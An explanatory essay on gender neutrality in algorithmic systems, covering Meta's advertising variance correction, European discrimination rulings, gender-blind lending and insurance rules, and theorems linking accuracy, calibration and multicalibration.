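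### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Companies seldom add neutrality to a system already in use, but Meta, Facebook's owner, did so under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department. Although the settlement covers only housing advertisements, Meta voluntarily extended its Variance Reduction System to advertisements for employment and credit.

The system compares two shares. The eligible ratio, e, starts from all the users who fit the advertiser's target. It is the share of all the advertisements those users saw on Meta in the past 30 days that went to, for example, the women among them. The delivery ratio, d, is women's share of the showings of this particular advertisement. What Meta calls the variance is

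½ (|e_women − d_women| + |e_men − d_men|)

Variance here means the share of showings that would have to move between women and men to match the baseline, and is unrelated to variance in statistics. If women's eligible ratio is 50 percent and they receive 60 percent of the showings, the variance is 10 percent. The baseline gives more weight to users who see more advertisements.

While an advertisement runs, the system measures its variance at intervals and multiplies the advertiser's bids by a correction factor. It can raise bids for users in the group that is seeing too little of the advertisement, lower them for the other group, or both. The model that chooses the direction receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, but not the user's gender or race. The summary must still contain proxies for gender, which Amazon's engineers could not overcome, because without them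 the correction could not shift the balance between men and women.

The result resembles the constraint in the admissions example, with a tolerance of 5 or 10 percentage points, but Meta has to meet it only for a set proportion of advertisements. Of the housing advertisements shown at least 1,000 times, 91.7 percent must have a gender variance of 10 percent or less, and 84.5 percent must have a variance of 5 percent or less. The corresponding targets for race, which Meta estimates from surnames and postcodes, are 81 and 61 percent.

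The consulting firm Guidehouse checks Meta's compliance every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculates the variances from totals that Meta supplies, but it does not run its own advertisements or receive information about costs.

### Who pays for the correction

Imana and colleagues tested the system independently in 2025. Each of their 36 comparisons used two copies of an advertisement, with the same budget of $20 and similar audiences. They labelled one copy as housing, which switches the system on, and left the other unlabelled. The advertisements were really for products such as golf, hair care, education and insurance, because Facebook does not allow unlabelled housing advertisements.

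In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. The gender comparisons are less informative, since the variance was under 5 percent in 15 of 18 even without the system. Meta does not publish the eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery of the advertisements that ran with the system. This assumes that the system hits its target on average, and may make those advertisements look closer to the target than they are.

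The findings on reach and cost do not depend on that assumption. With the system on, the average advertisement reached 9.8 percent fewer people, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12 percent. Some users therefore never see an opportunity they would otherwise have seen. Meta's income need not fall, because the advertiser's budget stays the same.

The correction can leave both groups worse off. In four of six tests, a hair-product advertisement that tended to reach Black women reached fewer people in both groups being compared. The settlement permits this effect, called levelling down, because variance measures only how evenly the showings are divided, not how many there are.

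The settlement has two other weaknesses. It counts showings instead of people, so with an eligible ratio of 50 percent, an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. It also gives every advertisement the same weight, whatever its size. Using data on about 33,000 political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could exempt the largest campaigns, leaving 79 percent of all showings uncorrected, and still meet the 81 percent target for race. They do not claim that Meta does this.

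Much of the loss in reach may be avoidable. In a further 36 comparisons, the researchers divided the $20 equally among separate campaigns for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In the vast majority of cases, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did for the same money. If delivery was also at least as even, Meta's system is off the fairness-accuracy frontier, with reach in place of accuracy. But equal budgets do not guarantee equal exposure, and the comparison was with corrected advertisements, so neutrality may still reduce reach compared with no correction. Employers can't use this method while Facebook forbids them to target one sex, but Meta could divide the budget for them.

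### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

European equality bodies have since examined Facebook's job advertisements under the law on indirect discrimination, which covers practices that appear neutral but put one group at a disadvantage. Like disparate impact in US law, indirect discrimination does not require intent, so the concept fits the kind of omission that Kearns and Roth describe.

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender when it showed job advertisements to Dutch users. The Clara Wichmann Foundation, a Dutch women's rights group, brought the case with Global Witness, a campaign group based in England, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Dotto (2025) reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job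 ads, European human rights body rules* that the institute concluded the algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it.

France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Global Witness had also brought the complaint in that case, with the women's groups Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. The watchdog recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make sure job advertisements do not discriminate. Meta rejected the ruling in early November, as Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

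In October 2026 Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Clara Wichmann, described the evidence behind the Dutch case in an interview for Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. Global Witness had taken real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid Facebook to advertise them with gender-neutral pictures and wording. Bannor said the test showed that Facebook selected audiences by gender. Neutral pictures remove one cause of skewed delivery that Ali and colleagues identified, but the platform can still choose an audience based on the occupation.

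Global Witness also objects that Meta changed its algorithm for such advertisements only in the United States, which its representative called "outrageous" in comments to CNN (2025). But extending the American system might achieve less than the group hopes. The audience for a hair advertisement run by Imana and colleagues was 60 to 65 percent Black without the system, 55 to 60 percent when the advertisement was labelled as employment, and about 43 percent when it was labelled as housing. With the employment label, the variance stayed above 10 percent, perhaps because Meta has no legal targets to meet for job advertisements. The comparison used a single advertisement and measured only race, so it does not show how much the system helps women looking for work.

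## Credit and insurance decided without gender

Meta's correction for advertisements is based on who sees them. Credit and insurance law more often restricts the information used in a decision, by forbidding companies to consider a person's sex. Kearns and Roth think this gender-blindness is a poor safeguard. Studies of lenders and car insurers offer a good test of the rule, because women are often lower-risk customers than men in both markets.

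In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 made it illegal to consider sex when evaluating creditworthiness, as MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) explains. Before then, credit managers relied on intuition, which often included false beliefs about women's ability to manage money, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Even a woman with a full-time job typically needed a man to co-sign.

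In INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, the management scholar Anton Ovchinnikov describes three approaches to regulating lenders' use of gender. Singapore lets lenders collect gender and use it in their models. Canada and the European Union let them collect it but not use it to decide on individual loans. The United States generally forbids both, except for mortgages.

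### The same loans under three kinds of law

In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) simulated all three approaches on public data from Home Credit, an international consumer lender. They trained machine learning models and conventional statistical models on the records of more than 300,000 borrowers, and compared the loans a firm would make with and without access to borrowers' gender.

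They measured discrimination as the gap between men and women in positive predictive value, here the share of approved applicants who repay. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender may have set a stricter standard for women. Removing gender made this gap nearly 2.8 times as large and reduced profit by about 0.25 percent. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* reports that, in one simulation, giving the models access to gender would have cut women's rejection rates by 30 to 50 percent and left men's unchanged.

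The rejection rates are easier to interpret than the factor of 2.8. If women are safer borrowers on average, some gap in repayment rates between approved women and approved men will tend to remain even when the lender holds everyone to the same standard of risk. The factor of 2.8 is also a ratio of two such gaps, and we cannot work out the size of either gap from their ratio.

Women lost out because they were better risks than men with similar files but were a minority of borrowers. Suppose that a lender approves anyone with at least a 90 percent chance of repaying. Among applicants with three years' work experience, 94 percent of women and 88 percent of men would repay. If men make up 80 percent of past borrowers, a model that cannot see gender predicts

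0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 94 = 89.2 percent

for all of them, and the lender turns everybody down. With access to gender, it would approve the women, much as the college could eliminate its errors by setting separate cut-offs. (The percentages are invented, but INSEAD Knowledge uses a similar example.)

Removing gender from the machine learning models also removed features that were useful only in combination with it. This happens because engineers build new features by combining existing ones, then keep those that improve prediction. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (de Oliveira and Ruiz, 2021) reports, from an early version of the study, that features relying on gender were on average 19 times more important for women than for men.

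Deleting gender hurt women in the loan data, where being a woman counted in an applicant's favour, but it helped female surgeons in the experiment with online biographies, where the pronoun "she" counted against them. Removing the information helps whichever group it would have hurt, and a legislature cannot know in advance which group that will be.

The study also provides evidence against the strong reading of Kearns and Roth's argument, that accuracy tends to destroy neutrality. Machine learning models predicted better than conventional ones and discriminated less, and access to gender improved profit while narrowing the gap. These results may not hold elsewhere, since Andreeva and Matuszyk, whose study of car loans appears below, cite work by Fuster and colleagues in which more advanced algorithms increased disparities between groups.

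### Equal accuracy, different borrowers

Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences*, examined about 79,000 car loans that a European bank made between 2003 and 2009. Women held 27 percent of the loans. The bank counted two missed payments in a row as a default, and 1.3 percent of women and 1.8 percent of men defaulted. Among borrowers whose other details were the same, a woman's odds of default were about 37 percent lower than a man's.

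| | Model with gender | Model without gender |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| Unmarried women rejected | 45% | 54% |
| Unmarried men rejected | 71% | 65% |
| Good female borrowers rejected | 12.4% | 16.3% |
| Good male borrowers rejected | 16.4% | 15.1% |

The figures for unmarried people assume the lender rejects 60 percent of them overall. The last two rows cover all borrowers in the test data, at a much more lenient cut-off. AUROC, used earlier for the résumé classifiers, here measures how well the model distinguishes bad borrowers from good ones.

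The two models were equally accurate, but a lender would have lent to different people depending on which one it used. In the toy version of Kearns and Roth's argument, this corresponds to ε being about zero, so a lender interested only in accuracy would have no reason to prefer either model.

Andreeva and Matuszyk conclude that leaving gender out of a credit model disadvantages women, and it does raise their rejection rates. But it also narrows the gap in rejection rates among unmarried applicants from 26 percentage points to 11, which brings the model closer to statistical parity. The gap in false rejection rates falls from 4 points in women's favour to about 1 point in men's. The gender-blind model is less well calibrated for women, however, because it ignores their lower odds of default and so overestimates their risk.

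Like most research on credit, the study covers only people who received a loan.

Removing gender did not reduce accuracy because marital status, income and occupation carried much of the same information. When Andreeva and Matuszyk removed those three as well, AUROC fell to 0.881, a small but statistically significant loss. A regulator who also banned these proxies would therefore make the predictions worse.

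### Ways around the ban

Kelley and colleagues tested four methods for a firm that cannot use gender in its decisions. De Oliveira and Ruiz give these results from the early version:

| Method | Change in discrimination | Change in average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Train on fewer men | −9.4% | −0.06% |
| Train on more women | −2.6% | +0.04% |
| Use gender only to choose the model's settings | −24.6% | −0.11% |
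| Guess each applicant's gender from other data | −62.1% | +0.01% |

The first three methods require a lender to have gender on file, which European and Canadian law permits. Balancing the data changes the average the model relies on. If women made up half the borrowers in the example with a 90 percent threshold, the blind model would predict a 91 percent chance of repayment for everyone with three years' experience and approve them all. The lender would then lose money on men with an 88 percent chance of repaying.

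The fourth method works best, but it defeats the purpose of a ban. A firm trains a second model in a country where it may collect gender data, then uses that model to guess applicants' gender elsewhere. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the guesses were up to 91 percent accurate, and gives later estimates of almost 70 percent less discrimination and 0.15 percent more profit. De Oliveira and Ruiz note that US law prohibits the method.

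Lenders can also build separate models for men and women. MIT Technology Review described preliminary results from a study, funded by the UN Foundation and the World Bank, in which separate models gave most women more credit. USAID (2024), the US government's aid agency, makes a similar case for using separate models when lending to poor women. It argues that models built on men and women together miss differences in how they behave. It also argues that the usual data on credit histories, assets and formal earnings already put women at a disadvantage, but separate models don't address that problem.

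### The Apple Card dispute

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched a credit card in August 2019. That November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that the card had given him 20 times the credit limit it gave his wife, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference. Customer service staff could not explain the decision to Hansson, who blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs replied that it did not know applicants' gender or marital status. Within days it raised both wives' limits to match their husbands'.

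New York's Department of Financial Services investigated whether the bank had broken the law through disparate treatment, the intentional use of sex in a decision, or disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral policy produces unequal results. The department reviewed thousands of pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and analysed the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants.

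It found no unlawful discrimination of either kind. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank could also explain each decision that someone had complained about to the department, using factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage. But the department criticised the bank's customer service and its failure to explain its decisions.

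A complex model, built for profit, gave some husbands and wives very different credit limits, and many people assumed that it was sexist. A large investigation then found ordinary explanations. This result should make us more cautious about suspecting such models of sexism, as Kearns and Roth's argument invites us to do. But it does not show that models are gender-neutral by default, because Goldman Sachs had a programme to check that its model ignored prohibited characteristics and would not have a disparate impact.

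The department's test also leaves an important kind of unfairness unmeasured. It used regression analysis, which in its simplest form fits an equation such as

credit limit = a + b × (credit characteristics) + c × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man)

and checks whether c differs from zero by more than chance. In the example with a 90 percent threshold, the blind lender turns down all applicants with three years' experience, so c is zero and the lender passes. Yet it has refused women who met its own standard of risk. The test compares people with the same credit file, but the same file can mean a different chance of repayment for a woman and a man.

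An auditor with repayment records can detect this. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from a large American online lender and found that its model overestimated the risk of lending to women. Including gender would correct the error but break fair-lending law. The finding concerns a different company, so it is not evidence that Apple's card had the same fault.

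Equal treatment of equal credit files does not show that the files themselves are fair. The department acknowledged that income, assets and credit history often reflect past discrimination, and that a lawful credit score can perpetuate it. Its report does not give approval rates or average credit limits for women and men, or explain how investigators identified applicants' sex when the bank said it didn't know it.

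### Car insurance after the Test-Achats ruling

European insurers used to charge men and women different prices openly. A 2004 EU directive banned sex-based differences in premiums and benefits for contracts made after 21 December 2007 (European Commission, *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance*, 2011). But Article 5(2) of the directive let member states keep such differences where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk.

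The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged Belgium's use of this exception for life insurance. The case reached the EU's Court of Justice. Kokott (2010), an adviser to the court, concluded in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* that using sex as a risk factor was incompatible with fundamental rights, because insurers were using it as a convenient substitute for habits and circumstances that are harder to record.

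In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2011), the CJEU struck down the exception on narrower grounds. The directive's purpose was equal treatment, and an exception with no time limit would let states avoid it indefinitely. This was incompatible with Articles 21 and 23 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibit sex discrimination and require equality between women and men. The court did not dispute the insurers' statistics, but accurate predictions did not justify the exception.

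The ban took effect on 21 December 2012. EWL and AGE Platform Europe had welcomed the ruling on behalf of women's and older people's groups in *ECJ ruling against sex discrimination in insurances key victory for women's rights* (2011), although insurers were warning that women would pay more for car insurance. Women had benefited from the old prices because they drive more safely on average. They had been worse off with pensions, because women live longer and an insurer that takes sex into account therefore pays a woman less each year for the same savings.

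According to Andreeva and Matuszyk, McDonald showed in 2015 that men and women still paid different car premiums because insurers could legally use features correlated with both sex and risk, such as occupation.

An invented example shows how much of the price gap between men and women can return when an insurer prices by occupation. Suppose that men cost the insurer €600 a year on average and women €400, that there are equal numbers of each, and that occupation itself has no effect on driving. If the insurer knew nothing about its customers, it would charge everyone €500. Now suppose it knows which of two equally common occupations each driver has, one 90 percent male and the other 90 percent female. It charges €580 in the first and €420 in the second. The average man then pays €564 and the average woman €436, which restores 64 percent of the €200 gap. If the occupations were instead 60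 percent male and 60 percent female, they would restore only 4 percent.

The ban also makes people of the same sex pay different premiums depending on their occupation. A woman in the mostly male occupation pays €580 instead of €400, although she costs no more to insure than other women. A man in the mostly female occupation pays €420 instead of €600.

Engine power is a harder case, because a powerful engine may cause accidents as well as indicate the driver's sex. The Commission's guidelines allow insurers to charge more for vehicles with powerful engines even if men drive more of them. Under EU law, such a criterion is not indirect discrimination if the company can justify it. Andreeva and Matuszyk complain that nobody has made clear how strong a correlation with sex is legally acceptable.

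### The case for blindness

The main argument for forbidding the use of gender is that people should be judged on their own records. In the car loan data, a model that used gender would rate a single man a worse risk than a single woman with the same job, income, car and loan, only because other men had defaulted more often, which he can do nothing about. Andreeva and Matuszyk reply that every predicted probability comes from the behaviour of a group, since nobody can estimate one from a single person. This applies to time in employment as well as to sex. But that does not make every grouping equally acceptable, and lenders used sex for decades to keep women from borrowing independently.

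Basic blindness is also easy to enforce. An inspector can check a model's list of inputs without choosing a definition of fairness, setting a tolerance or waiting years to see who repays. But the fourth method that Kelley and colleagues tested weakens this argument. If other data can reveal gender with 91 percent accuracy, a lender that wants to use gender can do so without listing it as an input, and the inspector would have to examine how the model uses hundreds of features.

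Letting lenders use gender also means trusting them with it. The studies that favour using gender found women to be better risks, so a profit-seeking lender would have used the information in their favour. In a market where women's records looked worse, the same permission would let a lender charge them more, as happened with pensions. A law that allowed gender only when it helped women would itself treat men and women differently. Kelley, in Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley*, accepts that firms holding such data need to take more responsibility for how they use it.

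Much of this defence applies to using gender in decisions, and less of it to recording gender to test the results. Kelley and colleagues want firms to be able to at least record gender for testing. The risk is that data collected for testing will be used in decisions or will leak.

### The rules in late 2026

The United States has moved towards judging lenders only on whether they ignore gender. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes the rules under the 1974 Act, published a rule that removed disparate impact from those rules. It took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) explains the agency's reasoning that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" sex, and that this phrase does not refer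 to an action's effects.

Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that the agency will therefore no longer use statistical analysis of outcomes to look for unintended discrimination under the Act. The National Consumer Law Center objected in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). Federal regulators are now less likely to act against a lender whose model ignores sex but rejects far more women than men. This is a serious gap if Kearns and Roth are right that most algorithmic unfairness is unintended. Greenberg Traurig notes that courts may not accept the agency's interpretation. The rule also leaves state laws in place, including those that New York's department enforces.

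The European Union has made testing easier. Since 27 July 2026, its AI Act has allowed companies to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias in any AI system. Previously, it allowed this only for high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds that the processing must be strictly necessary, a condition the European Commission had wanted to relax. Companies must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

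The amendment matters less for gender because sex is not among the sensitive categories in EU data protection law, which include ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. A European bank could already record its applicants' sex and compare its false rejection rates for men and women, subject to the ordinary rules on personal data. The amendment is more useful for checking whether a model that treats women fairly on average also treats women from ethnic minorities fairly.

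## What accuracy brings without being asked

A bank that trains a model only to predict repayment may get one kind of gender neutrality it didn't ask for. If the predictions are accurate enough, they are also nearly calibrated within groups. This means that about 90 percent of the women with a predicted 90 percent chance of repaying do repay, and the same is true of the men. Computer scientists have proved this, and it contradicts Kearns and Roth's broadest statement, that nobody should count on any property missing from the objective. But the same work shows that accuracy conflicts with other kinds of neutrality.

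### Calibration from accuracy alone

The result depends on how the designer measures error. Counting wrong yes-or-no predictions is not enough. If every applicant has a 60 percent chance of repaying, predicting repayment for all of them makes the fewest mistakes, but read as a probability, that prediction is 100 percent. Designers who want probabilities usually minimise squared error or a similar measure. For a person whose true chance of repaying is p, the expected squared error of a prediction s is

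p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)²

The first term is unavoidable. The second is zero only when s equals p, so this objective penalises every departure from the true probability.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, turned this fact into a theorem about groups. Their benchmark is the best possible score, which gives each person the true success rate of people with the same recorded features and the same gender:

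f*(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a)

Let L(f) be the average squared error of a model f, and L* that of the benchmark. The difference between them is the model's excess error. The calibration gap is the average distance between the score people receive and the actual success rate among people of their own gender with that score. For squared error, the proof gives

calibration gap ≤ √(L(f) − L*)

(The published theorem has a factor of 4 on the right, because it covers a related gap as well.)

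The proof starts from the formula for squared error, by which the excess error is the average of (f − f*)². Among the women who receive a particular score, the actual success rate is the average of f*, so it differs from their score by at most the average distance between f and f* within that group. Averaged over everybody, that distance is at most the square root of the average of (f − f*)², which is the right-hand side.

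The gender-blind lender from the discussion of credit shows how much room the square root leaves. Among its applicants with three years' experience, 94 percent of women and 88 percent of men would repay, but it gives everyone a score of 89.2 percent. With 80 percent men, the excess error is

0.8 × 0.012² + 0.2 × 0.048² ≈ 0.0006

This is tiny, but its square root is 0.024, so the theorem allows an average gap of up to 2.4 percentage points. The actual gap is 1.9 points on average and 4.8 points for women, who are the smaller group. With a threshold of 90 percent, a 4.8-point gap is enough to turn all of these women away. Liu and colleagues prove that no bound better than a square root is possible in general.

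They also separate the excess error into three parts. One comes from having too little data to find the best model in the class, and another from a class too simple to contain a good one. The third comes from missing information, when gender matters to the outcome but the recorded features don't reveal it. The lender's entire error is of this third type, so more data or a bigger model would not reduce it. A law that hides gender from a model can therefore remove the one kind of neutrality that accuracy would have brought. This may be what happened at the large American online lender whose model overestimated the risk of lending to women.

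Even without gender as an input, the other recorded features often contain enough information for a given score to imply about the same probability for women and men. Liu and colleagues tested this on the Adult data set, which records 14 characteristics of 48,842 people and whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model that produces probabilities, and sorted people into ten bands by score. With gender as an input, about the same share of women and men in each band were high earners. Without it, the match was only slightly worse, and the margins of error for women and men still overlapped in every band.

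The theorem applies to the recorded outcome, whether or not that outcome measures what matters. The health product that predicted medical costs could have been perfectly calibrated for costs and still passed over sick patients.

### Why equal error rates do not follow

Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that a calibrated score cannot have equal averages for women and men both among the qualified and among the unqualified, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Liu and colleagues calculate how large the overall disparity must be. They take the average score of the people of one gender with a given outcome and measure its distance from the average for everyone with that outcome. Averaged over the population, this distance is at least

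C × Q − 2√(L(f) − L*)

Q is the average distance between each gender's base rate and the overall base rate. C is the share of the variation in outcomes that even the best possible score can't explain. As the model improves, the subtracted term shrinks and the guaranteed disparity grows.

Suppose that half of the applicants are women, that 70 percent of the women and 50 percent of the men are qualified, and that the features explain half of the variation in outcomes within each sex. In a group with base rate q, where the features explain a share r of the variation, the best possible score averages q + r(1 − q) for qualified people. Qualified women therefore average 85 percent and qualified men 75 percent, while unqualified women average 35 percent and unqualified men 25 percent. Unqualified women score higher on average than unqualified men because a larger share of women are qualified. C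 × Q is about 5 points here, which matches each sex's distance from the joint average.

Accuracy does not guarantee statistical parity either. A calibrated score has to average 70 percent for women and 50 percent for men, so a lender or college that applies one cut-off will usually accept a larger share of the women than of the men.

These results prove a version of the strong reading for two of the four definitions of neutrality. When base rates differ, a score close enough to the best possible one must violate parity in average scores. If prediction is also imperfect, the score must violate equal treatment of the equally qualified too. The proof concerns average scores, not the false rejection rates that Kearns usually discusses, but those rates will normally differ as well when a lender applies a single cut-off to such scores. In the Adult data, training on more examples shrank the calibration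 gap but did not change the other disparity.

Liu and colleagues draw an awkward conclusion for anyone who, like Hedden, thinks fairness requires only calibration. Because ordinary machine learning tends to produce calibrated predictions anyway, such a person should be content with it, at least where there is enough good data.

### Calibration for many groups at once

A model can be calibrated for women as a whole and still misjudge Black women or older women, if overestimates for some cancel underestimates for others. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a stricter standard, multicalibration, which covers a large collection of overlapping groups. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, define it by means of auditors. An auditor c is a function that takes a person's features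 x and score f(x) and returns a number between −1 and 1. A model is multicalibrated to within γ if every auditor in a chosen class satisfies

|E[c(x, f(x)) × (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ

If c is 1 for Black women with scores near 70 percent and 0 for everyone else, the expression equals this group's share of the population times the average error in its scores. Smaller groups therefore get weaker protection. If γ is 0.01, the average error can reach 2 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population and 10 points for one that makes up a tenth.

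The original method for achieving this finds a group whose scores are wrong, corrects them and repeats. Each correction also makes the model more accurate. If the scores of a fifth of the population are 10 percentage points too low on average, adding 10 points to them reduces the mean squared error by 0.2 × 0.1², or 0.002. Kearns and Roth's premise is that the search takes any available gain in accuracy. Here that favours fairness, because the unfair scores are also the inaccurate ones.

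A corrected model is more complicated than the original and may fall outside the class H that the computer is searching. Logistic regression, for example, can reach its lowest possible error and still be miscalibrated. Błasiok and colleagues proved that neural networks of most sizes do not have this problem.

Suppose the auditors are all the networks with k nodes (the small computing units that make up a network), and the designer minimises squared error over networks with n nodes. Then for any α above zero, and for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, a network whose error is within ε of the lowest for its size is multicalibrated to within √(α + ε).

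1. Suppose an auditor finds a violation larger than √(α + ε). Adding a suitable multiple of the auditor's output to the score then reduces the squared error by more than α + ε.
2. The corrected model is itself a neural network, with n + k + 2 nodes.
3. If growing by k + 2 nodes lowers the best achievable error by no more than α, the original network must have been more than ε worse than the best network of its own size. This contradicts the assumption that it was within ε.
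4. The best achievable error lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks grow. It can therefore drop by more than α only a limited number of times, and those drops account for the unlucky sizes.

This theorem only requires the model to score close to the best network of its size, whereas Liu and colleagues' theorem requires it to be close to the best possible score. But for auditors with 98 nodes and a violation of about 0.01, there could be a million unlucky sizes. Błasiok and colleagues show that a small penalty for each node avoids them.

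They also list the theorem's limits. It assumes unlimited data and computing power, and it concerns the best network of a given size, which gradient descent may not find. It covers only groups that an auditor can identify from the recorded features, so those features must include gender or proxies that reveal it. The proxies that let a résumé screener penalise women can also let a lender's model estimate women's risk correctly. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that "fairness comes for free", since multicalibration is only one notion of fairness.

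### Tests on real data

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested whether ordinary training is enough in practice. They used nine data sets, including income, credit defaults, mortgage applications and medical spending, and defined between 10 and 20 overlapping groups in each, such as Black women and white women. They trained more than a thousand models on the five tabular data sets, then compared ordinary training with two kinds of correction: multicalibration, which is enforced group by group, and ordinary calibration, which adjusts all the scores together regardless of group.

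The table gives the calibration error of the worst-off group, in percentage points, for some of their models. The third column shows the error with the better of two multicalibration methods.

| Model and data | Ordinary training | With multicalibration | With ordinary calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medical spending | 8.6 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Naive Bayes, medical spending | 28.7 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
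| DistilBERT, online comments | 6.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 9.4 | 4.7 | 7.8 |

For the neural network in the first row, the differences are within the margin of error. Hansen and colleagues found the same on most of the tabular data, where models that already gave good probabilities, including random forests and logistic regression, gained almost nothing from a separate correction. The mortgage data were the exception, with gains of 3 to 7 points. Naive Bayes, a simple method known for overconfident probabilities, improved greatly, but mostly through ordinary calibration. On images and text, multicalibration helped in five of six cases.

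This broadly supports the theorems, but a model's scores can be wrong even when correcting them adds nothing. The neural network's scores were off by nearly 9 points for its worst-off group and by only 2.4 overall. Some of that is probably chance, since the medical data set has only about 10,000 records. The worst-off group also may not consist of women, so these figures don't measure gender neutrality directly.

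Correcting the scores can reduce accuracy. The methods work best on data the model has not learned from, so the designer has to hold some back from training. In the mortgage data, the split that gave the lowest worst-group error reduced accuracy by about 2 percent. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to how existing methods repeatedly round scores to a limited set of values.

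### Equally accurate models that treat gender differently

Correcting a miscalibrated score makes it more accurate, so optimizing for accuracy tends to produce calibration. Some other kinds of neutrality hardly affect accuracy. They correspond to the case in the toy version of Kearns and Roth's argument where ε is zero and incidental details of the search determine the outcome.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found a clear example in BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained five copies on the same text with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. They then trained each copy 20 more times for each of two tasks, again changing only the seed, which gave them 100 models per task.

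In the first task, a model rates how similar two sentences are. The researchers compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The difference between the two ratings measures how strongly the model associates a profession with women. They then correlated this difference with the share of women in each profession according to US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.3 for some models and as high as 0.7 for others, although all the models matched human similarity ratings about equally well (0.87 to 0.90).

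The second task was to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. The test sentences contained enough information to identify that person without using gender. All 100 models were between 96.0 and 96.5 percent accurate on ordinary text, but the correlation between their gender associations and the labour statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the design.

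More accurate models were not noticeably more gendered. The rank correlation between accuracy and gender association was 0.21 in the first task and 0.08 in the second, and both could be due to chance. D'Amour and colleagues also looked at where 20 versions of a single copy of the model disagreed most about sentence similarity, and found that stereotypes stood out. Some versions treated "man" and "nurse", or "woman" and "carpenter", almost as contradictions, and others did not.

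Gender-blindness is the definition of neutrality closest to this test, since a gender-blind model would give the same answer when only the pronoun changes. The experiment is good evidence for the weak reading, because a team that checked only accuracy could not have told the more stereotyped models from the less stereotyped ones. It is also evidence against the idea that fairness requires giving up accuracy, because the less stereotyped models performed just as well. But no model was neutral, since even the lowest correlations were well above zero. Trying more seeds reduced the problem without removing it.

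Researchers call the set of roughly equally accurate models for a task the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) formally defines two models as differing if they are within a small tolerance of each other on every chosen measure of performance but further apart than a second tolerance on some other measure, such as fairness. For example, at the college with equal numbers of men and women, cut-offs of 4, 5 and 6 all have an error of 10 percent, but a cut-off of 4 rejects no qualified women and a cut-off of 6 rejects more than a quarter of them.

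According to *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Black, Raghavan and Barocas concluded from such cases in 2022 that a company choosing among equally accurate models can pick a fairer one without giving up accuracy. They argued that disparate impact law should encourage companies to look for such models. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) describes a stronger reading of the law, under which companies would have a duty to search. American lenders now have less reason to search, since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its rules in 2026.

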